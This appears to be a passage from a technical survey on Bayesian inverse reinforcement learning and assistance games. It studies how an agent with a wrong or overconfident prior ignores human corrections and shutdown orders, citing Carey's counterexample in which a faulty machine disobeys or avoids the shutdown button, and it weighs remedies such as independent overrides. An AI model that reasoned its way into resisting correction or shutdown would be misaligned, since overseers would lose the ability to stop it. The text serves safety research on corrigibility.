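Neither paper varies the prior over a fixed set of rewards. Choi and Kim did so in gridworlds, but tested only the correct prior and a flat one. Gleave and Habryka's learned prior was partly wrong, but one or two trajectories were enough to correct it. These results don't show how apprentices behave when a prior is both confident and wrong.

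### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell made a safety proposal based on uncertainty about rewards. Bajgar and colleagues summarise it as saying that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. They describe Bayesian IRL as one possible way to implement these principles.

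The hope is that such a machine will let people stop it, because their wish to stop it is evidence about what they want. Suppose the machine has a plan worth either 1 or −1 to a person, and it assigns the bad outcome a probability of $b=0.4$. Going ahead without consulting her is worth 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows which case is true, letting her decide is worth 0.6 on average, since she will stop the plan only when it is bad.

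If the person gives the wrong instruction with probability $e$, following her instructions is worth

$$(1-b)(1-e)-be=1-b-e,$$

and ignoring them is worth $1-2b$. The apprentice therefore does better by its own lights to follow her only if $b>e$. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1 that the plan is good, and a person who errs 1% of the time, an order to stop raises the probability that the plan is bad from 0.1% to only 9%. The apprentice carries on.

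That is the right decision if the prior is correct. Milli and colleagues prove that, in their repeated game, a robot that plans for the correct posterior mean never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Their example is a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent uncertain about its reward may ignore a shutdown command if the person is likely to choose badly. If the prior is wrong, the same calculation leads the apprentice to dismiss a correction it needs.

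### Carey's counterexample

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a case in which a programming error has this effect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of the assistance game described earlier. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2-52\theta$. The person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The machine has the right prior over θ and learns about θ from the person's orders. But with probability 0.1, a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at $2+52\theta$.

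A faulty machine assigns the risky action an expected value of either 2 or 54, so it always chooses that action over the safe one. The person's orders can't change this, because they only inform the machine about θ. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever orders she gives.

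Adding a shutdown command after the risky action does not help if the machine treats the command as more evidence, because a faulty machine still calculates that continuing is better. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the command, the person can order the safe action, then order shutdown if the machine disobeys. She earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

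Even this protection fails if the machine can reach the payoff by a route where the command is unavailable. Carey considers two fixes. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes machines that work correctly shut down too, so the person gains nothing. The second is to reward the machine for shutting down with as much as it would have expected from continuing, which makes it indifferent between the two once it reaches the button. It then allows itself to be shut down if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so brings a small benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

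The sign error removes the true reward from the set the machine considers. Carey says that a wrong prior could cause the same problems after a trivial change to the example, and we can use his numbers to work out how wrong it would have to be. Suppose the machine has the correct reward function but considers $\theta=1$ unlikely, and the person gives the wrong order once in 200 times. An order to take the safe action multiplies the odds of $\theta=1$ by 199. The machine obeys if $2-52\,P(\theta=1)$ is then below 1, which means the probability must be above 1/52. So it ignores a single order only if its prior odds against $\theta=1$ exceed about 10,000 to 1. Because it could lose 50, it is cautious about much smaller risks than the apprentice was in the previous example, where the stakes were equal. But if the prior gives $\theta=1$ a probability of zero, the machine ignores every order, however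 often the person repeats it.

### Three replies

One reply is to broaden the prior. The simulations with superfluous features support this, at least for rewards that are weighted sums. Carey objects that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Any practical system will use approximations, which must also be free of errors. A shutdown button is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so he thinks it unwise to make the button depend on them.

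Another response is to check the model's fit before trusting it. Milli and colleagues have their robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally while it calculates how often it would have obeyed if it had estimated the reward from each order alone. This rate should be close to 100% with a good set of features, so a low rate suggests that features are missing, and the robot then remains obedient. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they were not. The check requires ten steps of obedience and works only if the early orders expose the error. Carey's machine makes only one consequential decision, so the person might already have lost 50 by the time a check could reveal the fault. In the old corridor, no check of fit can distinguish the goal reward from the button reward.

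The remaining reply is an override that does not depend on the inference. Carey favours guarantees that need only one small, verified part of the system to work, instead of the whole prior and reward function. However, an agent with such an override also obeys mistaken commands, including those of a child in a car. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the desired behaviour relative to specified circumstances, in which the agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests. Someone must specify these circumstances, and the agent must recognise them correctly.

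The alternative is to find conditions under which inference alone is enough. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the person has observed about the situation. Both will often fail with real users. The case for an independent override therefore seems strong even if one expects the prior to be good, because the override is valuable if the prior turns out to be wrong and does little harm otherwise.

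### Heavier tails and mixtures

A prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian pulls extreme estimates toward its center less strongly. The newcomer from earlier had a liking of 1 for a feature, while everyone else's was close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 observations that average 1, each with a standard error of 1, the Gaussian prior leads to an estimate of 0.17. With a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.1, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, the most probable value after the same observations is 0.89.

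The Cauchy distribution has no mean. An apprentice that plans for the mean reward could not compute it in a state without evidence, and the average reward over the worst 1% of cases would be negative infinity. Student's t-distribution with two or more degrees of freedom has a mean and still has heavy tails. QVIRL can't use either distribution because it needs Gaussian priors.

A mixture reserves some probability for a much broader prior. If it reserves 1% and the broad part is concentrated on the true reward, the true reward starts 4.6 nats behind, and ten choices at 0.46 nats each make up the difference. If the broad part is instead spread evenly over a million rewards, the true reward starts 18.4 nats behind and needs about 40 choices. A broad component is therefore practical when the demonstrations are informative. Neither remedy corrects a false belief about the part of the reward that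 behaviour never reveals, but a mixture can at least keep some probability on the alternatives, so that a cautious planner can take them into account.

### Results under several priors

An observer can also calculate the apprentice's policy under several priors. If they all lead to the same policy, the choice among them doesn't matter for that task. This need not multiply the cost of computation. The likelihood is the same under every prior, so an observer who has samples from one posterior can convert them to another by giving each sampled reward the weight

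$$w(R)\propto\frac{p_2(R)}{p_1(R)},$$

where $p_1$ is the original prior and $p_2$ the new one. This requires no further planning problems to compute the likelihood, although finding the new policy still takes one. It works poorly if the priors barely overlap. Among 1,000 samples, a region with a posterior probability of 0.1% will contain about one, and a region that $p_1$ excludes will contain none.

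Comparing priors shows disagreements that more data cannot resolve. In the rewired corridor, the cart goes to cell 3 under a state-only prior, but moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 under an independent prior on cell-and-button pairs. The comparison doesn't show which prior is right, so someone still has to choose one or find other evidence.

### Asking the demonstrator

The apprentice in the 2025 active-learning paper by Bajgar and colleagues aims for a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. For each possible starting state, it uses its posterior to simulate demonstrations and estimates how much information they would provide about whether its current actions are correct, nearly correct or wrong. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state with the highest estimate.

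On 10×10 gridworlds with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached its target of ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries, each for a single action. On 8×8 grids where any state could be the start, the new methods did about as well as the earlier value-at-risk method of Brown, Cui and Niekum. A method that queries the state where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict did badly. In one environment it kept querying a jail cell where all actions have the same effect, and learned nothing useful.

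The paper also proves an upper bound on the expected number of queries,

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and the target above, this is about 1.5 trillion. The bound establishes that the process ends but gives no useful guide to how many questions a person would have to answer.

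The formula holds for any prior because the probability 1 − δ is calculated from the apprentice's own beliefs. If its prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong one of two opposite rewards and δ is 0.01, its policy already meets the required confidence, so it doesn't need to ask any questions. An overconfident prior thus makes the apprentice less likely to ask the questions that would correct it. Bajgar and colleagues drew the rewards in their random gridworlds from the apprentice's prior, so their experiments do not test this problem. A simple protection is to require a minimum number of questions regardless of the posterior, though this takes some of the demonstrator's time.

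The way an apprentice approximates a wrong prior can make its errors worse. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite sample of rewards from the prior and ask questions to tell them apart. Any reward outside the sample has probability zero. As published, the method also gives each sampled reward a starting weight proportional to its prior density. This counts the prior twice, which distorts any prior that isn't uniform. For example, odds of 1,000 to 1 become 1,000,000 to 1.

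Melo and Lopes also merge rewards that make the same actions optimal in every state. This means fewer questions are needed in the original environment, but it would merge the goal reward with the button reward, and an apprentice that kept only the button reward would drive the wrong way after the rewiring. Demonstrations under different transitions could separate the two rewards. Bajgar and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis that chooses which transitions the demonstrator faces. In the corridor, that would mean swapping the wires before asking the driver for another demonstration, which is easy in a simulator but may be expensive or dangerous with real equipment.
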